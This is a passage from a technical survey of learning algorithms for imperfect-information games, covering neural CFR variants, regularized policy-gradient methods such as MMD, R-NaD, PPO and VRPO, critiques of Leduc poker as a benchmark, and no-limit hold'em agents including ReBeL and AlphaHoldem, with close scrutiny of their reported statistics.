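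Xu and colleagues instead clear the regret memory after each iteration and train the network to predict the previous network's output plus the new advantages. Before adding the two, they set negative outputs to zero and shrink positive ones slightly, by a factor that approaches 1 as training continues. They keep DREAM's baseline to reduce noise. This method is called VR-DeepDCFR+. Their second method, VR-DeepPDCFR+, also adds the next advantages in advance, on the assumption that they will resemble the latest ones.

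Because the memory is cleared, each iteration counts equally, however often the opponent's policy led to a decision. Deep CFR avoided this problem. In the Kuhn example, the new method starts with +1/2 for calling, halves it and adds −1/2, which gives −1/4, so the player folds, whereas CFR's totals favour calling. Xu and colleagues describe their method as a weighted form of CFR, but their theorems cover only the average value of the network's training targets and do not prove that the method converges.

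In tests over 10 million hands and four random seeds, the new methods still approached equilibrium faster than DREAM and Deep CFR with outcome sampling in most of the eight games, which included Kuhn and Leduc. Xu and colleagues chose two of the new methods' settings by searching for the lowest final exploitability but took most of the competitors' settings from earlier papers, so part of the advantage may come from tuning.

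In flop hold'em, four agents each trained on 100 million hands and played against five rule-based players, including one that raises aggressively with many hands and one that mostly calls. The table converts their results from chips, at 100 chips to the big blind.

| Agent | Average result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | +116 ± 12 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | +113 ± 9 |
| DREAM | −20 ± 31 |
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −78 ± 14 |

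The rule-based players estimate their chances as if the opponent could hold any cards with equal probability, so beating them is not evidence of near-equilibrium play. The losses are more informative, because an agent that loses 78 mbb/h on average to five fixed opponents is exploitable for at least that much if the matches split the seats evenly. Deep CFR with a simulator had reached an exploitability of about 18.5 mbb/h in the same game, but with a different network and settings. DREAM's result is consistent with breaking even, which is weak for a method whose original paper reported much lower exploitability than NFSP in this game.

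*Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (El Jaafari, 2025) shows how much these methods depend on their settings. It adds several safeguards against noisy and unstable training but keeps the regrets themselves in a table. In Kuhn poker, exploitability was 0.172 with all the safeguards and 0.156 with none. The best version, at 0.063, left out random exploration, which was meant to prevent extreme importance weights. In Leduc poker, exploitability was 0.239 with the best selection of safeguards and 0.370 with none.

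The largest importance weights El Jaafari observed in either game were between 1.7 and 3.1. These weights compare the probability of a whole hand under the current policy with its probability under the sampling policy. They leave out the division by the player's own chance of reaching a decision, which caused most of the noise in McAleer and colleagues' Leduc test. The extreme weights that the safeguards target did not arise, so tests on these two games could not determine whether the safeguards would help in a longer one.

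Deep CFR did poorly in a 2026 Leduc test by Reddi and colleagues, who suggest that covering only part of a fairly shallow game may magnify the network's errors. The limit of 100 iterations and the training settings are also plausible explanations, since Steinberger and colleagues had found that a version of Deep CFR did well in Leduc.

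## Regularized policy gradients and the case against small poker games

In NFSP and the neural versions of CFR, only the average of past policies approaches an equilibrium, and that average takes substantial resources to represent. The actor-critic agents of Srinivasan and colleagues played their current policy in Leduc, and it improved steadily, although the same update rules cycle in matching pennies. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, suggest that the steady improvement came from the agents' entropy bonus, which had a fairly high coefficient of 0.1. The bonus pulls the policy toward a fixed reference, here uniformly random play, which can make the current policy itself converge.

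### How the pull stops the circling

Perolat and colleagues first proved that learning without regularization can cycle in any two-player zero-sum game with hidden information, as earlier work had shown for games with a single decision. Their proof covers a family of learning rules that includes Hedge, the rule behind NeuRD. If the equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, the policies keep returning close to where they started and never converge.

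They then changed the rewards. Whenever a player takes action a in information state s, the player pays the opponent this amount, where ρ is the reference policy and α sets the strength of the pull:

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}$$

Suppose ρ is uniform over two actions and α is 0.2. A player who takes an action with probability 0.9 pays 0.12 chips, and a player who takes an action with probability 0.1 receives 0.32. The game stays zero-sum because one player receives what the other pays.

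In matching pennies, let x and y be the players' probabilities of heads, and let u and v be the logarithms of x/(1−x) and y/(1−y). Both logarithms are zero at the equilibrium. With a uniform reference and very small Hedge steps, they change at these rates:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2(2y-1)-\alpha u\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=-2(2x-1)-\alpha v$$

Without the last terms, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. The last terms always push u and v toward zero, so the players spiral inward. Near the equilibrium, with α = 0.2, the distance shrinks by about 72% each lap.

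### Recovering the equilibrium of the real game

The pull also moves the point where the players settle. This effect is absent in matching pennies, whose equilibrium is already uniform, but it appears in the earlier Kuhn example, where the only open choices are whether to call with the Queen and whether to bluff with the Jack. At equilibrium, the players do each one time in three. With a uniform reference and α = 0.1, they settle on calling 48% of the time and bluffing 32% of the time, which gives a NashConv of 0.027 chips. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers NashConv to 0.005, but the players then spiral in much more slowly.

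Perolat and colleagues instead kept the pull strong and moved the reference. Once the players' policies settle, they become the new reference and learning starts again. In the Kuhn example with α = 0.1, the seventh round ends with calling at 34%, bluffing at 35% and a NashConv of 0.005. Under the theorem, each round brings the policies closer to equilibrium in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Exploitability can still rise between rounds, as it does in this example when NashConv goes from 0.014 after the third round to 0.017 after the fourth.

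The proof assumes that every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability, so it does not cover Kuhn poker, where an equilibrium player never folds the King. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the result still holds in such games.

In Leduc, their neural version reached a NashConv of 0.10 when they gradually reduced α from 1 to 0.05. They compared this with 0.12 for NFSP, which is twice its published figure of 0.06. If the published figure already sums over both players, NFSP did better.

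### Magnetic mirror descent, R-NaD and PPO

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, built the pull into the policy update instead of the rewards. Their method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), chooses the next policy at an information state by solving:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Big]$$

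- **The sum** is the expected winnings under the critic's current estimates. On its own, it would put all the probability on the best-looking action.
- **The term with α** penalizes distance from the reference policy ρ, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet.
- **The term with η** penalizes distance from the current policy, so a small step size η means a small change.

The solution has a simple form:

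$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

With α = 0, MMD is the Hedge update. Suppose a Kuhn player with the Queen calls a bet 10% of the time, although calling breaks even and folding loses a chip. With η = 1, Hedge raises the calling probability to 23%. MMD with a uniform reference and α = 0.2 raises it to 27%, because the reference also pulls the probability up toward 50%. If the opponent never changes, the calling probability under MMD converges to 99.3%, so the player still wrongly folds about once in 150 times.

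A policy like this belongs to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. Sokota and colleagues proved that a version of MMD that works with whole-game plans converges to such an equilibrium exponentially fast. There is no such proof for the version used in reinforcement learning, which updates each information state separately, but it converged in their tests on Kuhn, Leduc and two other small games.

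To approach a true equilibrium, they either weakened the pull over time or let the reference trail behind the current policy. With exact values in a table, both variants matched or beat CFR in these four games, but CFR+, a faster version of CFR, beat them both. In Leduc, MMD needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an exploitability that the 2020 reward method had reached after 200,000.

Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD) is the large-scale version of the reward method. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) used it to train DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego from self-play and won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players. R-NaD adds the pull toward a reference policy to both players' rewards, updates the policy with NeuRD, and periodically replaces the reference with the current policy.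 As Holeček and Lisý note, R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD with a fixed reference has a guarantee only for the altered game. R-NaD's guarantee assumes that each round is solved exactly, which neural network training does not achieve.

PPO, a general-purpose method from single-agent reinforcement learning, contains counterparts to all three MMD terms. It raises expected winnings. It limits each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, often 10% or 20%. Its optional entropy bonus is the same pull as MMD's with a uniform reference, because for n actions the two quantities differ only by a constant:

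$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\text{uniform})=\log n-H(\pi)$$

Here H is the entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely.

| | MMD | R-NaD | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Fixed, usually uniform | An earlier policy, replaced periodically | Uniform, through the entropy bonus |
| Where the pull acts | Policy update | Both players' rewards | Policy update |
| Policy update | Expected winnings minus a KL penalty for large changes | NeuRD | Advantages with clipped probability ratios |

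Despite these similarities, PPO had a poor reputation in games with hidden information. Sokota and colleagues found in their neural-network experiments that more training did not reliably make PPO less exploitable. But they tuned MMD's settings and left PPO at its library's defaults, which included no entropy bonus.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO's bad reputation came from poorly chosen settings. They hypothesized that well-tuned generic policy gradient methods match or beat methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. Double oracle keeps a pool of policies, solves the small game of choosing among them, and expands the pool with a best response to that solution.

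They compared seven algorithms:

- **Generic policy gradients:** PPO, MMD, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains the policy and the critic in alternating phases.
- **Methods from game theory:** NFSP for fictitious play, PSRO (policy-space response oracles) for double oracle, ESCHER for CFR, and R-NaD.

The test needed games large enough to require generalization but small enough to score exactly. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making rising claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The other games, Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, use 3×3 boards and hide each player's pieces from the opponent. Dark Hex players try to connect opposite edges, and phantom tic-tac-toe players try to get three in a row. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again in the classical version and loses the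 turn in the "abrupt" version.

OpenSpiel ran out of memory on all five games with 256 GB available. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes each pair of payoffs only when needed and measures exploitability exactly in under two minutes.

The tuning stage took 5,250 runs, with 50 random settings per algorithm and game. Retesting the best five settings with new seeds took another 1,750. Each run lasted 10 million steps and used a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. The project took over 345,000 processor hours.

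None of the methods from game theory outperformed the generic policy gradients in any of the five games. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all of them, and PSRO had only occasional success in classical Dark Hex. NFSP and R-NaD matched the policy gradients in a few cases but usually did worse. PPO, PPG and MMD were about equally good.

The trained policies also played each other, taking each seat half the time. The last three columns show MMD's average result when a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

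| Game | Information states (millions) | First player's equilibrium value | MMD against NFSP | MMD against ESCHER | MMD against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 | 0.02 | +0.09 | +0.32 | +0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 1.00 | +0.23 | +0.52 | +0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.38 | +0.19 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 | 0.67 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 | 0.55 | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.28 |

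MMD's results against PPO and PPG were all within 0.03 of zero. R-NaD came close to the policy gradient methods in some games and lost to them in others.

The entropy bonus mattered most. Average results were best with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular PPO libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who used those defaults would have seen PPO fail, as people expected from the literature.

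### How far the comparison reaches

Rudolph and colleagues write that they have not established their hypothesis. They tested only five games, four of them similar, and only one method from each game-theoretic family, although dozens of variants exist. Their search changed numerical settings by powers of two, so it could have missed good settings far from the defaults. In preliminary tests, every algorithm kept improving after 10 million steps, so longer tests could change their ranking.

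The starting points of the search favoured the policy gradients. All three began with the entropy coefficient from the original MMD work, which had already done well in two of these games, while the other methods mostly started from the defaults in their source code. Samuel Sokota, who led the MMD work, helped produce the comparison, but so did Gabriele Farina, who helped develop ESCHER. The researchers published the results of every run, and for PSRO they tried a second search with much longer training per policy, which did worse.

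The slow convergence of fictitious play may explain part of NFSP's result. Rudolph and colleagues ran exact table-based algorithms on the board games. After 512 iterations, in the games other than classical Dark Hex, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.10 to 0.29, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for basic CFR. Even a neural network that imitated fictitious play perfectly would therefore learn slowly in these games.

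### The criticism of Leduc and of matches

The same paper argues that the field had been using the wrong tests. Of the 24 earlier papers it surveys, 21 used Leduc. The largest game for which any of them reported exact exploitability was a version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information states, less than 1/200 the size of the smallest game in the new set.

According to Rudolph and colleagues, Leduc rewards a nearly exact policy for a small number of information states that the agent visits repeatedly, while a large game requires reasonable play in a vast number of states the agent has never visited. Ten million steps are enough to visit each of Leduc's 936 information states more than 10,000 times on average. In abrupt Dark Hex, the same number of steps can reach fewer than 40% of the states.

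*NashPG* provides direct evidence that small and larger games can favour different methods. Its method adds a KL penalty to PPO that pulls the policy toward a regularly updated earlier version of itself. The paper also investigates why R-NaD had done poorly by replacing NeuRD with PPO while keeping R-NaD's altered rewards and moving reference. This change could make results worse in Kuhn and Leduc but improved them substantially in larger games. A researcher who chose between the two versions by their Leduc scores could have kept the one that does worse in larger games.

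Matches between agents are the usual alternative in large games. Rudolph and colleagues object that winning is not transitive, as the cycle of Kuhn policies showed. They also object that researchers have not agreed on common opponents, so results from different papers cannot be compared. They suggest that unclear match results may have made PPO harder to tune, since a settings change can help against one opponent and hurt against another.

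Other researchers have started to use the new games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures exact exploitability in both abrupt board games and reports that 3×3 is the largest Dark Hex board on which it could do so within its computing budget.

### What the result implies for poker

None of the five games is poker, and four of them involve no chance. In those four, the only hidden information is the opponent's moves. In poker, the deal adds noise to every result, and a critic has to average over it. The first player in classical Dark Hex can also always win with a fixed sequence of attempts, so the game, unlike poker, does not test whether an algorithm can learn to randomize.

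Liar's Dice is the game in the set most like poker, with private chance outcomes, public claims and bluffing. NFSP also had its narrowest loss to MMD there, by a margin of 0.09, which means it won about 45% of games. The advantage of policy gradients over NFSP may therefore be smaller in poker than in the board games, although a single game is weak evidence.

The best entropy coefficients may not carry over either. The entropy term is weighed against the payoffs, which never exceed 1 in the five games but reach 13 chips in Leduc. Unless a program rescales its advantages, the same coefficient has a much weaker effect in Leduc. This may be one reason why PPO's exploitability oscillated in the Kuhn and Leduc tests of Reddi and colleagues.

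The direct evidence from poker mostly agrees with the larger comparison. *NashPG* tested its method against MMD, R-NaD, NFSP and PSRO with five seeds each and the same network for every method within a game. In Leduc, *NashPG* matched or beat the lowest exploitability among the other methods, but in Kuhn it was only comparable. NFSP and PSRO often learned more slowly across the test games, even though both used PPO to train their best responses. *NashPG* also beat all four in no-limit hold'em matches, with its largest margins against NFSP and PSRO.

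These results make a tuned PPO agent a necessary baseline for any new poker method, but they do not show that policy gradients beat neural CFR in poker. *NashPG* left out CFR-based methods because of their poor results in the 7,000-run comparison, which included no poker games.

### What small poker games still offer

An exact best response takes roughly a million times less computing time in Leduc than in the new games, so researchers can score every stage of training and repeat a run with many seeds on an ordinary computer. *NashPG* used Kuhn and Leduc this way to test a range of strengths for the pull. Noise disrupted learning when the pull was too weak. When it was too strong, MMD settled far from equilibrium, while *NashPG* and R-NaD only learned more slowly. A value of 0.2 worked well for all three methods, and the study used it in every larger game.

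Known solutions also help researchers find mistakes in their programs. When Rudolph and colleagues ported NFSP to another software library, they checked the new version by reproducing NFSP's learning curve in Leduc. Kuhn poker allows an even closer check, since its full set of equilibria can be written as a few formulas.

Leduc can also expose problems that games without chance cannot. Holeček and Lisý found that, in Leduc, a standard training rule for learned models of a game can make the models stop recording random events, such as which card the dealer has turned up. Four of the five larger games could not have revealed this problem because they have no random events.

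A bad Leduc score is therefore often more informative than a good one. If an algorithm stays highly exploitable in a game with 936 information states, more training data is unlikely to fix the problem. Small differences between agents with low exploitability mean much less, because the best Leduc agent may be the one that stores exact probabilities most precisely.

### Kuhn poker as a test of exploration

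Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, object that both the small games and the newer, larger ones involve little or no difficult exploration, because an agent does not need a long chain of correct actions before it sees a useful reward. In Kuhn poker, for example, an agent that acts at random finds every possible betting sequence within a few dozen hands.

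Their harder version of Kuhn poker puts a small navigation task before each decision. The player starts on a grid with one square for each poker action and has 10 or 20 moves to reach the chosen square, which is the minimum needed. A player who ends anywhere else forfeits the hand and loses one chip more than in the worst normal result. The opponent cannot see or affect these moves, so a program can work out how often the player reaches each square, convert this into an ordinary Kuhn policy, and compute its exploitability exactly. Lanier and colleagues did the same with four-card Goofspiel.

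Random movement almost never succeeds at the longer distance. With four equally likely directions, a player reaches a given square 10 moves away at most once in about 4,000 attempts, and one 20 moves away at most once in about 6 million. Training lasted 16 million steps, enough for only 800,000 attempts of 20 moves.

Lanier and colleagues trained PPO with two kinds of regularization. One was the entropy bonus, and the other, from *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), pulls the policy toward a moving average of the network's past weights. Without the navigation task, both reached similarly low exploitability in Kuhn poker and in Goofspiel. With the navigation task, ordinary self-play often failed to find some of the squares, and it learned nothing useful in Goofspiel at the longer distance.

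Their remedy, Data-Augmented Game Starts, begins some or all training games from positions partway through 1,000 recorded games. The recorded players chose their card actions at random but knew how to reach the squares. Self-play from these positions kept improving at both distances. The method needs a simulator that can start from any recorded position, including its hidden cards, so it is not strictly model-free.

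Starting training games in the middle can also teach the wrong policy when information is hidden. Suppose the first player makes a secret choice that the second must guess. If training always starts after a choice from the recorded games, the second player learns to respond to the recorded players instead of its real opponent. Lanier and colleagues built such a game, and the exploitability of agents trained only from recorded positions stayed above 0.7. Starting half the games from the beginning, and giving the network the type of start as an input, largely removed the problem. Agents showed little sign of this bias in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel.

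## Full-size no-limit Texas hold'em

Researchers have computed exact exploitability for games as large as limit hold'em, which has about 3×10¹⁴ information states. No-limit Texas hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds has about 10¹⁶¹, too many for an exact calculation. Three agents have played the no-limit game well without grouping cards: ReBeL (2020), AlphaHoldem (2022) and VRPO (2026). ReBeL looks ahead using the rules of the game, while the other two choose each action with a single pass through a neural network.

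### What full size adds

At the first decision, the player in the small blind can fold, call, or raise to any whole amount from 200 to 20,000 chips. The player therefore has 19,803 legal actions, whereas a Leduc player never has more than three. No agent can try them all often enough to learn their values separately, so designers shorten the list or give it some structure.

Payoffs also vary far more. A player can lose at most 13 chips in Leduc and 24 big blinds in limit hold'em, but 200 big blinds in the no-limit game. Most hands end with a few big blinds in the pot, but occasionally a player loses a whole stack. Critics usually learn by minimizing squared error, so an error of 100 big blinds on one hand counts as much as errors of one big blind on 10,000 hands.

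Without exact exploitability, the evidence consists of matches and of lower bounds such as local best response.

### ReBeL, which learns and searches

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference point. Its agent, ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), adapts the approach of AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by looking ahead during both training and play.

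Ordinary lookahead fails when information is hidden. Suppose rock-paper-scissors pays double whenever either player picks scissors. At equilibrium, each player picks rock 40% of the time, paper 40%, and scissors 20%. If a program looks one move ahead and fills in the equilibrium values, all three choices are worth zero, which gives it no basis for choosing the 40-40-20 mixture over playing rock every time.

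ReBeL avoids this by searching a different but equivalent game. In a simple example, two players each receive one card from a 52-card deck and may not look at it. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who can see the card picks the action at random using the probabilities announced for that card. Both players can then calculate how likely each is to hold each card, so neither has private information. A position in this game, called a public belief state, consists of the public events and these 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. In hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands, so 2,652 of the 2,660 inputs to ReBeL's value network are probabilities.

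During training, ReBeL repeats the same procedure from the start of a hand to its end:

1. It builds the game tree from the current public belief state to the end of the betting round.
2. It runs CFR on this tree, and the value network estimates what every hand is worth at the tree's edge.
3. It stores the values that CFR found for the starting position as training data for the network.
4. It moves to one of the positions at the edge and starts again.

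ReBeL searches in the same way in real matches, where the opponent does not announce its policy. It picks one CFR iteration at random and assumes that both players followed that iteration's policies. Brown and colleagues proved that, with an accurate value network, this approximates equilibrium play on average.

The ReBeL paper reports exploitability in a reduced game where both players automatically check or call in the first two rounds, which still leaves about 2×10¹¹ information states. On one fixed set of shared cards, ReBeL was about as exploitable as the policy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full tree. A network trained on random belief states instead of self-play learned nothing useful.

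ReBeL uses little poker knowledge. It does not group cards, even when they differ only in suit, and it has to learn what a hand is worth after both players have bet everything. It still uses a short list of hand-chosen bet sizes, with at most eight or nine actions per decision (the paper gives both numbers). If an opponent bets some other amount, ReBeL adds that bet to its search tree. ReBeL is not model-free, because it builds this tree from the rules for every decision. It needed 90 machines with eight graphics cards each to generate its training data.

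| Opponent | ReBeL's result (mbb/h, ± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Slumbot | +45 ± 5 |
| Baby Tartanian8, winner of the 2016 competition | +9 ± 4 |
| Dong Kim, a top professional | +165 ± 69 |
| Local best response | +881 ± 94 |

Kim played 7,500 hands, and the score in the table uses AIVAT. In plain chips, ReBeL won 358 ± 188 mbb/h. The two uncertainties imply a standard deviation of about 16 big blinds per hand without AIVAT and 6 with it, which is a useful reference for other matches. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 ± 78 mbb/h, but the uncertainties are too large for the two results to rank the programs. Local best response had to call in the first two rounds and could choose between only four actions afterwards, so its heavy loss does not put an upper limit on how exploitable ReBeL is.

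### AlphaHoldem, which only learns

Two years later, *AlphaHoldem*, by Zhao, Yan and colleagues, dropped the search. Their agent learned through self-play with a modified form of PPO, training for three days on one machine with eight graphics cards. It takes 2.9 milliseconds per decision.

The network receives the cards and the betting as two separate stacks of grids. Each card grid has a row for every suit and a column for every rank, with a 1 marking each card. The six card grids show, respectively, the private cards, the flop, the turn, the river, all shared cards, and all cards the player can see. The 24 betting grids each represent one action, with up to six actions in each of the four rounds. Their columns are the nine betting options: fold, check, call, five bets from half the pot to twice the pot, and all-in. Their rows record what each player did, the sum of the two players' rows,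 and which options were legal.

This format keeps every card distinct, but it still reflects design choices. Zhao and colleagues use convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in a grid. In this layout, a pair is two marks in one column, a flush is five in one row, and a straight runs across neighbouring columns. An opponent's bet that falls between two options must still be assigned to a column, which brings back the translation problem of older programs.

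Zhao and colleagues changed PPO's loss in three places. PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, but this does not limit the loss when a bad action has become more likely. If the probability of a raise goes from 1% to 20% and the raise did 50 big blinds worse than average, the ratio is 20 and the loss term is 20 × 50 = 1,000. One of the changes caps the ratio at 3 in such cases, which reduces the term to 150.

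The other two limits keep the critic's training target between a loss of the chips the player has put into the pot and a gain of the chips the opponent has put in. The published description could mean the chips in the pot at the time of the decision or the final totals. In the first case, the limits shrink the targets for hands that end in large pots, which reduces noise but biases the critic's early estimates. In the second, no actual result could exceed the limits, so they would only correct errors in the critic's own estimates.

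The agent does not play only against its current self. It meets a pool of its strongest earlier versions, ranked by Elo rating, a score calculated from match results. Zhao and colleagues tested each part of the design by replacing it, with a tenth of the full training:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaHoldem | 1,597 |
| Cap on the ratio only | 1,308 |
| Standard PPO loss | 1,257 |
| Self-play against the current version only | 1,033 |
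| No betting history in the input | 896 |
| Cards and bets together in one stack of grids | 359 |
| Cards and bets as a plain list of numbers | 78 |

The format of the input mattered more than the learning rule. The plain list, which builds in the least knowledge of poker, did worst by a wide margin, though a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Elo ratings also rank agents in a single order of strength, which may not exist in poker.

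### A margin of 16.91 over a home-made DeepStack

Zhao and colleagues write that AlphaHoldem beat Slumbot by 111.56 mbb/h and DeepStack by 16.91 mbb/h, both "with statistical significance". The DeepStack result is not significant, because the 95% confidence interval in their own table is 16.91 ± 22.34, or about −5 to +39. With the same margin and noise, the match would have needed about 175,000 hands instead of 100,000 for the interval to exclude zero. The result against four professionals, 10.27 ± 65.13 over 10,000 hands, is not significant either.

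The original DeepStack was never released, so the opponent was OpenStack, a version that Zhao and colleagues built themselves. They spent three weeks on 120 graphics cards generating its training data. OpenStack beat Slumbot by 103.08 mbb/h over 100,000 hands, similar to the result of another group's DeepStack reimplementation. This is fair evidence that OpenStack is strong, but it doesn't show that OpenStack plays as well as the original.

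The intervals look too narrow. An interval of ±16.06 mbb/h after 100,000 hands implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 big blinds per hand, and the interval for the OpenStack match implies 3.6. In ReBeL's match with Kim, the standard deviation was 16 big blinds per hand in the raw results and 6 after AIVAT reduced the variance. Zhao and colleagues do not name any method for reducing variance. At 16 big blinds per hand, the 95% interval after 100,000 hands would be about ±100 mbb/h, so the win over Slumbot would be barely significant and the margin over OpenStack would be far too small to measure. Zhao and colleagues released records of the hands against Slumbot and the professionals, so other researchers can recompute the intervals for those matches.

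### Why random opponents make PPO's estimates noisy

In May 2026, Zhiyuan Fan and Gabriele Farina of MIT introduced variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO) in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Farina had also worked on the earlier comparison in which tuned PPO was hard to beat in hidden-information games. VRPO keeps PPO's clipped update and its regularization toward uniform play, but changes how the agent estimates the value of its actions.

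PPO normally estimates an action's advantage with generalized advantage estimation (GAE). A critic estimates the player's expected winnings V at each point of the hand, and GAE adds up the later changes in this estimate, together with any reward. The critic may see both players' cards because the agent uses it only in training.

Matching pennies shows the problem. Suppose the first player secretly picks heads, and the second player then picks heads or tails with equal probability. A perfect critic values the position after the first choice at 0, since heads and tails are equally good. When the second player chooses, the value jumps to +1 or −1, and GAE adds this jump to its estimate for the first player's choice. The estimate for heads is therefore too high in half the games and too low in the other half.

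In a game without hidden information, this noise fades as the players settle on one good move in each position. But in matching pennies, the second player must keep choosing at random at equilibrium, so the noise remains no matter how long training lasts.

VRPO's critic instead estimates Q(s, a), the value of each action, and calculates V(s) as the average of these values under the current policy. Here s is the full situation, including the hidden cards. The two estimates are:

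$$\hat A^{\text{GAE}}_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\big[r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+k+1})-V(s_{t+k})\big]$$

$$\hat A^{\text{VRPO}}_t=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\big[r_{t+k}+V(s_{t+k+1})-Q(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\big]$$

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later steps. In matching pennies, the value no longer jumps when the second player chooses, because Q already equals the resulting +1 or −1. The estimate for heads is therefore always 0.

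The same happens in Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player bluffs with the Jack, and the second player holds the Queen and calls one time in three. The bluff loses 2 chips when called and wins 1 otherwise, so it averages zero. With a perfect critic and λ = 1, GAE's estimate for the bluff still has a standard deviation of 1.4 chips, while VRPO's estimate for this deal is the same every time.

AIVAT, by Burch and colleagues, uses a similar correction to remove luck from match scores. VRPO applies the correction during training and also averages over the cards the dealer could have turned up. Fan and Farina proved that with λ = 1 the method gives an unbiased policy gradient even if the critic is wrong, though a poor critic adds noise. With a sufficiently accurate critic, the error is smaller than that of GAE with a perfect V. In practice they used λ = 0.95, which can leave some bias. In hold'em,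 the new critic made each training iteration 9.2% slower.

### What VRPO gained in games with exact scores

Fan and Farina first tested VRPO on Liar's Dice, abrupt Dark Hex and abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, with five seeds per method. In each game, VRPO was more than 15% less exploitable than all four baselines, which were PPO, PPO with a critic that sees hidden information, MMD and PPG.

The size of the gain depends on the settings. The main comparison used a base strength of 0.1 for the pull toward uniform play, and VRPO performed best at this strength in all three games. In a separate test of four strengths, the baselines often did better at 0.05. The table gives exploitability from that test.

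| Game | VRPO at 0.1 | Best baseline at 0.1 | Best baseline at any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.095 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.103 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.099 | 0.111 | 0.102 |

When each method uses its own best pull strength, VRPO's advantage shrinks to about 9%, 14% and 3%. The difference in Liar's Dice is smaller than the standard errors. With a weak pull of 0.02, VRPO was also the most exploitable method in all three games. The evidence still favours the new estimator in the two board games, but by less than the headline figure.

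### A million hands against Slumbot

Fan and Farina trained VRPO for 63 hours on four graphics cards, over about 328 million hands, compared with 2.7 billion for AlphaHoldem. The trained agent then played a million hands against the 2022 version of Slumbot and won by 33 ± 19 milli-big-blinds per hand.

They do not label this ±, but it is probably one standard error, which they use elsewhere in the paper. A standard error of 19 mbb/h after a million hands implies a standard deviation of 19 big blinds per hand, close to the 16 in ReBeL's match with Kim. If ±19 were a 95% interval, the standard deviation would be under 10 big blinds, which is too low for uncorrected results with stacks this deep.

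The margin is about 1.7 standard errors above zero, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +70 mbb/h. If VRPO and Slumbot were evenly matched, VRPO would do at least this well by luck about 4% of the time. Fan and Farina do not call the result a decisive win, and the safer conclusion is that VRPO played at least roughly even with Slumbot. Fan and Farina could have used AIVAT to narrow the interval without playing more hands, since they had VRPO's full policy.

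Training pulls the policy toward uniform play, which leaves small probabilities on bad actions, such as going all-in before the flop. To remove them before the match, Fan and Farina sharpened the policy by raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling. This turns a 60–40 choice into about 98–2, so the agent rarely mixed unless two actions were almost equally likely. Slumbot does not adapt, so it could not exploit this. In limit hold'em, NFSP's greedy policy also benefited from facing opponents that do not adapt. Fan and Farina measured exploitability in the smaller games without sharpening, so those scores do not show how exploitable the match policy is.

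The hold'em experiment also does not isolate the new estimator's effect on playing strength. Fan and Farina trained two PPO baselines on the game and found that VRPO's advantage estimates varied much less, but they report a match against Slumbot only for VRPO. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues tested their hold'em agents with local best response. This test would be easy to run, because an agent that does not search can quickly compute its action probabilities for every possible hand.

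### How much structure VRPO keeps

A VRPO agent chooses the size of a raise as a three-digit number in base 16, picking one digit per step. The number counts units of 10 chips, a tenth of a big blind. A raise to 1,230 chips is 123 units, or 7 × 16 + 11, so the digits are 0, 7 and 11. Folding, calling and going all-in each take one step. No step has more than 16 options, so the critic can average over all of them.

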